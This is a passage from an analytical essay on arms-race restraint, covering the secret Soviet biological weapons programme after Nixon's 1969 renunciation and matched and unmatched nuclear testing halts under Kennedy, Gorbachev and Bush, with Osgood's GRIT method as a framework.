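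Analysts still disagreed about what this proved. Most members of the intelligence committee that studied the accident thought it highly probable that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department accepted that the accident involved germ-warfare stocks, but not that anyone was still producing them. Keeping old stocks would also have broken the treaty, but it would not have shown that the Soviet Union was racing.

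The treaty gave no right to inspect, so nobody could settle the matter by visiting. The Carter and Reagan administrations complained six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats answered that the complaints were damaging the treaty. Proof of the leak came after the Soviet Union collapsed. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon's White House to give up biological weapons, led a team that worked out where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) shows that most of them lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site. Livestock died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak.

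The full scale of the programme became clear through defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989. In May 1990, Britain and the United States quietly asked Moscow to shut the programme down. Biopreparat and the military-industrial authorities drafted a denial, and Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, took it to the foreign ministry, where the deputy minister, Victor Karpov, replied that he knew "none of what is written here is true". Leitenberg writes that Politburo papers prove Gorbachev also knew, yet Gorbachev repeatedly denied the programme's existence to President Bush and Margaret Thatcher.

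The same papers contain the best evidence of what might have stopped the programme sooner. The prospect of foreign inspectors achieved more than the biological weapons treaty had in 11 years without inspections. In November 1986, three years before Pasechnik defected, the Politburo was already discussing how to destroy the stockpile, because a treaty then under negotiation would ban chemical weapons and bring inspectors to Soviet sites. The military and Biopreparat won repeated delays, and advanced research continued, but between 1989 and 1991 they destroyed the stocks and removed the machines that filled the bomblets.

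British and American officials made their first visits to Soviet laboratories in 1991, and their hosts lied to them about what they were seeing. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered an end to the programme, but he let the men who had run it keep their jobs. He also agreed to let the visitors into military laboratories, but his negotiators argued about procedures until the talks collapsed in 1996. Those laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote 20 years later.

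### Did Moscow think the Americans were cheating?

Soviet officials told their scientists that the American programme had secretly continued. The usual theory was that the US Army had closed its own laboratories but passed the work to universities and private companies. Raymond Zilinskas reports that all the former weapons scientists he and Milton Leitenberg interviewed for their 2012 history had attended KGB briefings on the supposed programme. According to CISSM, the KGB never produced any evidence of it.

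The United States had been unusually open. Journalists watched it dispose of the weapons, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories. He complained that the visit was superficial. In a sense he was right, since no tour of empty buildings could disprove a theory that work continued elsewhere. Strategic Air Command's intelligence officers had reasoned the same way about the Soviet Union when they imagined missiles hidden in monasteries.

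The Americans had also given Moscow a reason to be suspicious. From 1959 an army sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, posed as a traitor and passed nerve-gas secrets, some genuine and some invented, to Soviet handlers. Publishers Weekly's *Cassidy's Run* describes this as an FBI and Defense Department operation to misdirect Soviet chemical research. From about 1965 the FBI and the army ran a similar deception about biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, its organisers began falsely reporting that America was secretly continuing its programme. One of their channels was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the Americans, whose role *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the messages only in 1971 and had them stopped.

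| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1967 | A secret Soviet decree calls for preparations to match the American chemical and biological programme |
| November 1969 | Nixon renounces biological weapons, and the false reports of a hidden American programme begin soon afterwards |
| Mid-1971 | The deception ends |
| End of 1971 | The Central Committee approves the expansion |
| April 1972 | Both countries sign the treaty |
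| August 1972 | Petrovsky visits the former American laboratories |

The deception could have influenced the Soviet decision, but Petrovsky's unsatisfactory visit could not have, because it took place eight months after the decision. Stopping the messages in 1971 would not have undone any effect they had. The Americans could hardly have told Moscow that the reports were false without exposing their double agent, so the reports presumably stayed in Soviet files.

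Experts disagree about how much harm the deception did. In their book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call it "a horrendous mistake". They also suggest that it may have led to a large expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). It may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the United States had never stopped its biological weapons work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. But in 2014 Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed Soviet officials and senior scientists, and the Central Committee papers available to him do not mention the deception.

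Both views can be right, since a false report might increase the production of one weapon without causing the whole programme. The lack of any mention in the papers is only moderate evidence, however, because those Leitenberg obtained date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision, and the military archives are closed.

The leaders' own beliefs are harder to establish. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known from raw reports that the American programme had ended, while people further down heard only the official version. As late as May 1990, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the defence industry, told Gorbachev in a memorandum that the Americans also had a biological weapons programme. But the memorandum contained other falsehoods, so Zaikov may not have believed this claim. By then, Soviet intelligence had failed for almost 20 years to find a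 single American site.

I think the race belief was sincere among some scientists and officers and mostly an excuse at the top. The expansion had enough support without it. Ovchinnikov wanted laboratories, Smirnov wanted to save his programme, and the general staff wanted any technology the Americans might develop. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that communists would have to "string along with the capitalists for a while" and meanwhile continue their big military programmes. Leaders who think like that are in a prisoner's dilemma, and reassuring them does not help. But the deception did harm, because American reports would have contradicted any Soviet official who wanted to argue that the Americans had stopped.

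### What the United States lost

Two of the four premises of the disarmament argument held in this case. The Soviet Union continued its programme after the United States stopped, and it pulled ahead. By the 1980s it had by far the largest and most advanced biological weapons programme in the world, while the United States had none.

Falling behind in biological weapons turned out to be tolerable for the United States, though. Soviet biological weapons consisted of spray tanks for medium bombers and bombs full of small bomblets, and neither could reach the continental United States outside Alaska. Alibek later said that Moscow had planned to put germs on its SS-18 intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that nobody had ever completed or tested such a weapon. The Soviet Union also could not threaten anyone with an arsenal it denied having. CISSM raises the possibility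 that the programme had no real military plan and had run out of control.

America's allies had more to fear, since the most likely targets were Europe, NATO's forces there, and China. Zilinskas writes that in a war, NATO countries would have been poorly prepared even for attacks on their crops and livestock. The United States could still have responded with nuclear weapons, as Nixon intended, but a president might have hesitated to do that over an epidemic in Germany whose cause was uncertain. American intelligence on the Soviet programme was also so poor in the 1970s that a surprise was quite possible. Relying on nuclear deterrence was reasonable, but it was never tested in a war.

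An American biological arsenal might not have reduced these dangers. Gas masks, vaccines and quick diagnosis protect soldiers from germs, and Nixon had kept the research on them. Biological weapons would have let NATO retaliate in kind, but it could already threaten nuclear retaliation, which was much worse.

Keeping the American programme probably would not have restrained the Soviet one either. The two had coexisted for a quarter of a century, and the 1967 decree cited the American effort as a reason to do more. Soviet scientists also learned from the American programme. Some of them said that an article and a book by Theodor Rosebury, who had worked on the American wartime programme, were the main reason for the Soviet build-up of the 1950s. The standard Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American one whose design the Pentagon had published. Leitenberg observes that almost every line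 of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in the American programme before 1969. If Fort Detrick had moved on to genetic engineering, its scientists would have given the Soviet programme more to copy, and Ovchinnikov's warning about the Pentagon would have been true.

The renunciation may have helped the Soviet sceptics for a while. Zilinskas thinks that officers who considered biological weapons pointless could have drawn support from the American decision to abandon them as militarily useless. These officers lost the argument, but they might have had no case to make if the American programme had been growing. Others in Moscow probably saw the American withdrawal as a chance to get ahead. Without the general staff's records, nobody can tell which effect was larger.

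The better criticism of Nixon is that he gave up a bargaining chip for nothing. He could have offered to close Fort Detrick in exchange for inspections, though I doubt that Brezhnev would have agreed, since Soviet leaders accepted on-site inspection of their weapons only under Gorbachev. Nixon could also have ended the American program without signing a treaty that nobody could enforce. But the treaty helped 18 years later, when Britain and the United States confronted Gorbachev in 1990, because they could ask him to keep a Soviet promise rather than do them a favour.

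### The treaty elsewhere

Nixon's advisers had worried about poorer countries at least as much as about the Soviet Union, so those countries are a fairer test of his decision, and the results are reasonably good. More than 180 countries have joined the treaty, and no government now says that it has biological weapons or wants them. A few members and signatories cheated. South Africa ran a small secret programme in the 1980s, and Iraq, which had signed but not ratified the treaty, filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty still has no inspectors, because the United States rejected a draft agreement on verification in 2001.

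It is hard to say how much of the restraint elsewhere is due to the treaty. Most governments would probably have found biological weapons as awkward to use as the Pentagon did. But the weapons are cheap, and the technology to make them has spread to almost every country with a drug industry, so one might have expected many more than a handful of secret programmes. An openly growing American arsenal would have suggested to other governments that the weapons were worth having. The Soviet programme could have done the same once it became public, and it gave any government that wanted to leave the treaty an excellent excuse, but none has left.

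## Nuclear restraint that was matched and restraint that was not, 1963–1991

Nixon asked for nothing in return when he gave up biological weapons. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood had already proposed a different kind of unilateral restraint, in which a country in an arms race takes small, public, conciliatory steps and invites its rival to do the same. Kennedy in 1963 and the first President Bush in 1991 did roughly this, and the Soviet Union began to reciprocate within days. Mikhail Gorbachev did much the same when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, but the United States kept testing throughout the 19-month halt.

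### Osgood's rules

Osgood found some hope in the arms race itself. In a talk to a Harvard disarmament group, covered in The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he argued that the great powers were already in the habit of answering each other's military moves. If threats drew threats, conciliatory steps might draw conciliatory steps. He called the method GRIT, short for Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes his six rules, which amount to this:

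1. Take bigger risks only as the rival reciprocates.
2. Vary the steps, so that some are economic, scientific or cultural and they take place in different parts of the world.
3. Don't let the rival predict what the next step will be, or where and when it will come.
4. Be sincere, because allies and enemies will soon notice if you are not.
5. Announce each step before taking it, present it as part of a deliberate policy, and invite a reply.
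6. Continue for a considerable time, even if the rival does not reply or causes trouble elsewhere.

Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, adds that the invitation should not name a specific reply, because a suspicious rival will think any specific demand is excessive. Bunn also argues that if the rival does something warlike, the country should respond firmly enough to show that it is not weak, but not so harshly that it ends the experiment.

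GRIT begins with unilateral restraint, but it makes any risky step conditional on the other side reciprocating. *Unilateral Initiatives*, a critique from 1965, distinguishes GRIT from unilateral disarmament on similar grounds, because GRIT allows no step so large that the other side cannot respond in kind.

If a step is small enough to be safe, an insincere rival could also take it as a trick. Osgood's sixth rule helps with this. In the trust dilemma of the first section, a country raced because it was only 60 per cent confident of its rival's restraint and needed to be two-thirds confident to hold back. Suppose a sincere rival would certainly take a given small step, and an insincere one would take it 80 per cent of the time. One such step raises the country's confidence to 65 per cent, which is still too low. A second raises it to 70 per cent, and the country holds back. This assumes that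 each new step gives an insincere rival a fresh reason to stop pretending. If the rival can fake ten steps as easily as one, repeating them does not make it more believable.

### Kennedy and the atmospheric tests

The superpowers had tried a matched halt before. In March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would stop nuclear testing if the United States and Britain did too, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). All three stopped that autumn, after hurrying through a last round of tests. According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), Khrushchev ended the halt by resuming testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin and under pressure from his military. Kennedy resumed underground tests within about two weeks but waited until the following spring to test in the atmosphere. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons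 in 1961 and 1962.

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy tried again in a speech at American University in Washington. He said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and "We will not be the first to resume" (Council on Foreign Relations, *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*). He said nothing about stopping underground tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni pointed out in his 1967 article "The Kennedy Experiment" that the United States gave up little by this pledge, because American scientists had plenty of data to digest from the 1962 tests and could get more underground.

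The Soviet government stopped jamming the Voice of America so that its citizens could hear the speech, and printed the full text in *Pravda* and *Izvestia*. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. Five days after the speech, he announced that he was halting production of strategic bombers, and within another week the two governments had signed an agreement to set up a hotline. On 5 August, eight weeks after the speech, the two governments and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

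Over the next year, both sides also announced cuts in military spending, in the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons, and in their troops in Central Europe. They consulted informally before each announcement but did not negotiate the details or verify the cuts. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

The treaty left out underground tests because verifying a ban on them would have required inspectors. An explosion in the air leaves radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away, but an underground explosion produces a tremor that can look like an earthquake. The Americans at first wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Kennedy was eventually willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev offered two or three and would go no higher. He had bluffed about his missiles for years, and inspections could have exposed this. He later wrote that inspectors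 "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

Because of this gap, the treaty did much more for public health than for disarmament. Burr and Montford cite a government study's tentative finding that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. But the treaty made underground testing routine. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it only after Kennedy accepted their conditions, which included continued testing. The New York Review of Books (1970) called disarmament negotiations a "theater of delusion" and gave this treaty as the outstanding example.

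Etzioni thought the thaw stalled in the autumn because it had worked too well, with the Soviets proposing steps that Washington had to answer or spoil the mood. West Germany was objecting more and more bitterly, an election year was coming, and Kennedy's officials did not want to go much further. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Bunn argues that Etzioni missed the steps that continued under President Johnson.

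### Gorbachev's nineteen months

In April 1985, a month after coming to power, Gorbachev stopped deploying SS-20 missiles, which were aimed mainly at Europe, and asked the United States to stop deploying its own missiles there. Reagan refused because a freeze would lock in a large Soviet advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*. By then the Soviets were also offering to stop nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, though they might cancel if the Americans did not follow.

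Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing without waiting for the United States. He first promised to refrain until the end of 1985, then extended the halt four times, finally to 1 January 1987. After that, he said the Soviet Union would still refrain if the United States did. An American test in early February ended the halt, and the Soviets tested a bomb on 26 February. A Soviet official counted 26 American tests during the halt, four of them unannounced, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Test Not Part of Series* (1987).

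The Reagan administration gave several reasons for continuing to test. It said it had to test existing weapons to keep them effective, and that there was no fully reliable way to detect Soviet cheating. It also had new weapons to develop, including a warhead for the Trident II submarine missile and an X-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, that was supposed to shoot down missiles. American officials complained that the Soviets had rushed through their own tests just before stopping.

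They also doubted his motives. In August 1986, FBIS (1986), the government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, judged that Gorbachev's latest extension seemed designed mainly to appeal to Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. That was probably part of his purpose, as it would be for any leader who wanted to change a rival's policy. But the halt was still real, and it lasted a long time for something meant only as propaganda.

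During the 19-month halt, Soviet laboratories could not test new designs while the Americans tested theirs. Zubok explains in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that Soviet leaders had been determined since the German invasion of 1941 never again to have inferior weapons, and wanted nuclear parity with the United States whatever it took. So the halt was also a political risk at home. But the technical damage was largely temporary. By September 1987 the Soviets had carried out 16 tests since resuming, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*. That is about 2.4 a month, compared with 1.4 a month for the Americans during the halt.

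Gorbachev broke one of Osgood's rules, as Bunn explains them, by asking for a specific reply. He wanted an end to American testing, which was the reply Reagan's officials least wanted to give. An open invitation would probably not have persuaded them to stop testing either. They intended to test for as long as the United States relied on nuclear weapons, whatever Moscow did, just as a player in a prisoner's dilemma defects whatever the other player does.

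### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The halt had more effect on verification. In October 1985 Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that Moscow would let foreigners run seismometers continuously around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, calls this an "astonishing reversal" of Soviet secrecy. In 1963 Soviet leaders had refused to admit even a handful of inspectors.

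*Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) describes how the NRDC quickly raised $1 million from American foundations and Charles Archambeau, a seismologist at the University of Colorado, recruited a team. By July 1986 the team was in Kazakhstan with portable instruments. Their first recordings showed earthquakes but no tests, and they took them to a scientists' conference in Moscow that included a session with Gorbachev. Velikhov had organised the conference to show Soviet leaders that the world was paying attention to the halt. Gorbachev extended the halt again the following month.

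The scientists set up three stations around the site and planned similar ones in Nevada, but their access was limited. Days before resuming tests, the Soviets told the Americans to switch off their equipment for at least three days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*. The scientists could use the stations to confirm that the Soviets were keeping their promise, but not to collect data on Soviet bombs. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is similar.

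The project weakened the argument that a test ban could not be checked. Opponents of a ban had long claimed that the Soviets could make an explosion's tremor 300 times weaker by setting off the bomb in a huge, deep cavern. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* calls such claims exaggerated, and instruments close to the test site would have made hiding an explosion harder still. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests if the Soviets also refrained from larger tests and accepted monitoring. Congress dropped the measure in October to avoid undercutting Reagan just before he met Gorbachev in Reykjavik.

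The two governments agreed in September 1987 to begin full negotiations on nuclear testing. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. By then they had also signed a treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases. The NRDC's seismologists were one cause of these changes, because they had shown Soviet officials, at little risk, that Americans could work beside a secret site without learning much they shouldn't. There were other causes too, since Soviet negotiators had already accepted inspections of military exercises in Europe in September 1986.

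The United States did not stop testing until September 1992, when Congress imposed a moratorium. The Soviet Union had conducted its last test in October 1990, and Kazakhstan closed the Semipalatinsk site in August 1991. According to the Wilson Center's *The Nevada-Semipalatinsk Movement and the International Citizens' Congress*, the Kazakh president gave much of the credit to a popular movement against the tests. Gorbachev's 1985 halt may have helped make these later ones possible, but the American halt came seven years after it, too late to be called a reply.

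### Eight days in 1991

On 27 September 1991 President Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the nuclear warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles. It had about 1,300 of the shells and 850 of the warheads abroad. He also took strategic bombers off alert and ordered tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, removed from surface ships and attack submarines.

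Gorbachev replied eight days later, on 5 October. He promised to destroy Soviet nuclear mines and the same kinds of ground-launched weapons, and to take tactical nuclear weapons off ships. He also took 503 intercontinental missiles off alert and announced a new one-year halt to nuclear tests. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin confirmed these promises for Russia and added to them. By that summer, both sides had withdrawn the weapons they had promised to bring home. By contrast, START, the first treaty to reduce the two countries' long-range weapons, had taken nine years to negotiate.

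Koch, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*, writes that Soviet leaders and America's closest allies learned of Bush's plan only hours before his speech. Most of the plan did not depend on a Soviet reply. Only the proposals for talks and for a formal agreement, which became the second START treaty, required reciprocity.

Bush could do this because he was giving up weapons his own generals did not value. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a study for General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had found nuclear artillery expensive, trouble-prone and largely obsolete. The Pentagon's civilian policy staff, under Paul Wolfowitz, strongly opposed the study's recommendation. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was falling apart, with thousands of small nuclear weapons spread across its territory. After hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, Bush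 became convinced that Soviet instability was itself a serious threat.

Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, find that Moscow agreed for much the same reasons. Like Bush, Soviet leaders did not want those weapons in the hands of breakaway republics. A negotiated treaty might have come too late, since the Soviet Union ceased to exist 12 weeks after Gorbachev's speech.

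The initiatives were fast, but nobody could check the results. Western estimates of the Soviet stock of tactical weapons in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 to almost 22,000, so outsiders knew neither the starting number nor how many weapons remained. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian defence expert, put the total at 21,700 and calculated that Moscow had promised to destroy about 13,700 of them. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a senior State Department official, said that Russia did not seem to have kept all its promises. The Russian foreign ministry answered that the initiatives had been goodwill gestures, not obligations. Later American administrations repeated the charge, especially about warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles.

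Without inspections or an agreed count, neither side could prove its case. The Americans had also kept some options open. Civilians at the Pentagon insisted on storing many of the warheads for naval cruise missiles, and the United States did not decide to retire them until 2010. Even if Russia kept several thousand weapons it had promised to destroy, its cuts were far larger than any treaty had required.

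### What matched restraint had in common

| | Kennedy, 1963 | Gorbachev, 1985–87 | Bush, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the side that moved first | Low, since underground tests continued | Higher, with 19 months of tests lost | Low, since the army did not want the weapons |
| Reversibility | Easy, though preparing tests takes months | Easy | Hard for destroyed shells, easy for stored warheads |
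| Visibility to the rival | High | High, with seismometers near the site | Low for warheads in storage |
| Rival's own wish to stop | Strong by the summer | Weak | Strong |
| Reply in kind | Treaty in eight weeks | None during the halt | Matching cuts in eight days |

The step that required the greatest sacrifice went unmatched. In theory, a suspicious rival should find restraint more convincing when it requires a greater sacrifice, because an insincere country is less likely to make one. But convincing the rival helps only if doubts about your sincerity are what keep it from stopping. Reagan's officials were suspicious of Gorbachev, but they would have wanted to conduct nuclear tests even if they had trusted him completely.

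The visibility of one side's restraint also did not predict whether the other would match it. Gorbachev made his testing halt easier to see than any earlier Soviet restraint, but the United States did not match it. In 1991, Bush and Gorbachev exchanged promises that neither could check. They could do without inspectors because neither side would have gained much by cheating. A few hundred hidden artillery shells could not have overturned the balance between countries that each still had thousands of long-range warheads. Verification mattered more in 1963, when it determined which tests the treaty covered.

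It was easier for Kennedy and Gorbachev to stop testing first because each could resume if the other side took advantage. Being able to resume also makes a promise to stop less convincing, as the Americans had learned when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Three episodes are too few to separate these influences, but the rival's wish to stop fits the outcomes better than any other factor in the table.

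### Whether the first step caused the reply

If the rival already wanted to stop, the first step may not have achieved much. Etzioni treated 1963 as a fair test of the theory that conciliatory gestures bring conciliatory replies, and thought the results supported it. Historians have since found that much was already under way before Kennedy's speech. Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev had been writing to each other secretly, and Kennedy announced in the speech itself, *American University Commencement* (1963), that they had agreed to hold talks in Moscow. The Soviets had accepted the idea of a hotline that April. Khrushchev was already relying on missiles in place of bombers, so stopping bomber production was hardly a sacrifice.

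The limited test ban is better evidence for Etzioni. The Americans had proposed one in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev rejected it outright until the late spring of 1963. He accepted it publicly on 2 July, three weeks after the speech. But he had other reasons to change his mind. His quarrel with China was nearing a crisis, and the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as the government that refused to stop poisoning the air. Khrushchev also feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons. The speech probably made it easier for him to accept a ban that was becoming attractive anyway.

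Kennedy may not have been following Osgood. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, but McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech and that Bundy himself had not heard of GRIT until long afterwards. Still, a method can work for someone who has never read about it.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista explains Soviet restraint in the 1980s through politics inside the Soviet Union. He argues that American and Soviet scientists who worked together gave reformers in Moscow ideas and arguments. Because power there was so concentrated, a physicist Gorbachev listened to could change policy quickly. American scientists could speak freely to Congress and the press but had much more trouble changing the Reagan administration's policy. On this account, the halt was not simply a response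 to American strength, and the United States failed to match it as much because of politics in Washington as because of anything Gorbachev did.

According to Koch, Bush needed little persuasion in 1991 because he would have made most of his cuts anyway. Moscow also had its own reasons to cut. But both governments had wanted to get rid of many of these weapons before September 1991 and had not agreed to do so, as can happen in a trust dilemma. By going first, Bush let Gorbachev cut Soviet weapons without appearing to surrender them, and both governments avoided years of negotiation over how to count artillery shells.
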